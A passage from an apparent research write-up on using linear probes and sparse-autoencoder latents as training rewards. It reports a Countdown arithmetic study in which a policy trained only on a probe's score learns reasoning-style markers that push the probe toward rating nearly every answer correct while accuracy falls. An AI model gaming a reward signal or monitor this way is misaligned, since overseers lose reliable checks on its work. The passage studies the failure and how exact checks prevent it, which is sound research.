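Wehner and Fritz also tried a direct penalty. They trained the same model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss, so the training gradients passed through the probe. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it. The penalty had little effect, even though both uses of the probe involved the same concept and model.

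### A near-perfect probe as the only reward

The clearest failure comes from *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course report by Yeung and Ramaswamy (June 2026). They trained a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer. After ordinary training with that program as the reward, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98.

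The probe was useful as long as the policy did not train on it. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Yeung and Ramaswamy then continued training the policy with the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the only reward.

| Training step | Average probe score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58.2% |
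| 40 | 0.69 | 52.8% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1% |

By the end, the probe rated almost every answer as correct, although two thirds were wrong. In a second run, which started from a model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 29.8% to 16.6%.

The probe seems to have relied partly on style. In the model's ordinary answers, phrases such as "step by step" and numbered steps were correlated with correct arithmetic. Yeung and Ramaswamy checked each answer for seven such markers. At least three appeared in 15% of answers from the model trained on the checking program and in 100% after the second run, and the markers' correlation with correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. This strongly suggests that the policy learned to produce the style without the arithmetic. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose training a probe on right and wrong answers written in the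 same style, but they did not test this.

They reloaded their copy of the model from the latest policy in each round, so the result doesn't directly test the permanently frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used. But style is a property of the text, so a probe with the same flaw would probably overrate such answers on a frozen copy too.

Keeping the checking program in the reward prevented the collapse. When the researchers multiplied the probe's score by the program's, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe's score. Final accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 60.7% for training on the program alone. There was also no collapse when they used the probe only to select which four of eight answers to learn from, while the program still supplied the reward. Neither method reliably improved accuracy. Both methods need a correct check for every answer, and where one exists the probe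 adds little. The study is small and has not been peer reviewed, but the failure is hard to dispute in this setting because the program checks answers exactly.

### What should carry over to latents

A frozen copy should keep a latent's scores fixed in the same way as a probe's, but it would also preserve any gaps caused by absorption. A latent that does not activate on false court citations at the start of training would not activate on them later either.

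Random errors should also do less harm than predictable ones when the reward comes from latents, since the difference depends on the reward's values, not their source. An outside check that limits the reward for a wrong answer should help with latents too. The training experiments with latents fit this pattern so far, since the one that improved a language model's accuracy kept a program's check of the final answer in the reward.

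Wong and colleagues could retrain a probe on examples of the hack, which is the most effective remedy for probes. A single latent has no close equivalent, because its direction stays fixed unless someone retrains the dictionary. The same examples might even show that no single latent covers the behaviour.

It is also unclear whether a dictionary would contain a latent for the judgement that worked best as a reward. The correction probe has to compare a claim with its proposed replacement and predict whether the replacement is true, and it can combine information from many tokens. A latent that responds to falsehood or to apologetic language would not be enough.

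The Countdown result does not settle the main argument for latents. An SAE would not learn the stylistic cue from labelled answers as the probe did, but someone searching for the latent that best separates right answers from wrong ones might still pick one for "step by step". Repeating the experiment with a latent would be an easy way to find out, because the model is small, training took only 100 steps, and a program can check every answer.
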